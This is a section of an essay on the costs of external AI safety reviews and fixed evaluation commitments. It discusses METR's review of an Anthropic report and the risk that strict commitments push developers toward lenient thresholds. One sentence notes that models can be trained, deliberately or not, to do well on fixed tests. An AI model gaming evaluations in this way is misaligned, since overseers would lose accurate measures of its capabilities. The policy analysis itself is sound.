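### Costs

METR began its official review of Anthropic's February report on 6 March and sent the company near-final versions on 27 April, more than seven weeks later. By then, Opus 4.6 had long been on sale. Making every release wait for such a review would delay useful products, including tools that defenders need. Reviewers who work inside the company could start earlier, while a model is still in training. A developer could also release a model with stronger safeguards and relax them if the review is favourable.

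Fixed plans can also make evaluators less observant. A tester who notices an unexpected ability should pursue it, even if the plan does not mention it. The developer can allow this by reporting planned and exploratory tests separately, so that readers know which tests the staff chose after seeing other results. A developer can also train its models to do well on fixed tests, deliberately or not.

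The most awkward drawback of strict commitments is that they encourage lenient thresholds. The more a developer loses by crossing a threshold, and the harder it is to loosen one later, the more reason it has to set the threshold high at the start. A threshold can look strict and never trigger, whatever the reason for choosing it. For example, even a perfect model could not have met Anthropic's 2025 criterion of a fivefold improvement in planning scores. An outside reviewer could catch such cases before testing by checking whether any model could score above the threshold. Graduated consequences would weaken the incentive to set thresholds high. If a score of 42% required closer monitoring and only a score of 60% stopped a release, the developer would have less to lose by setting the lower threshold where the evidence suggested.
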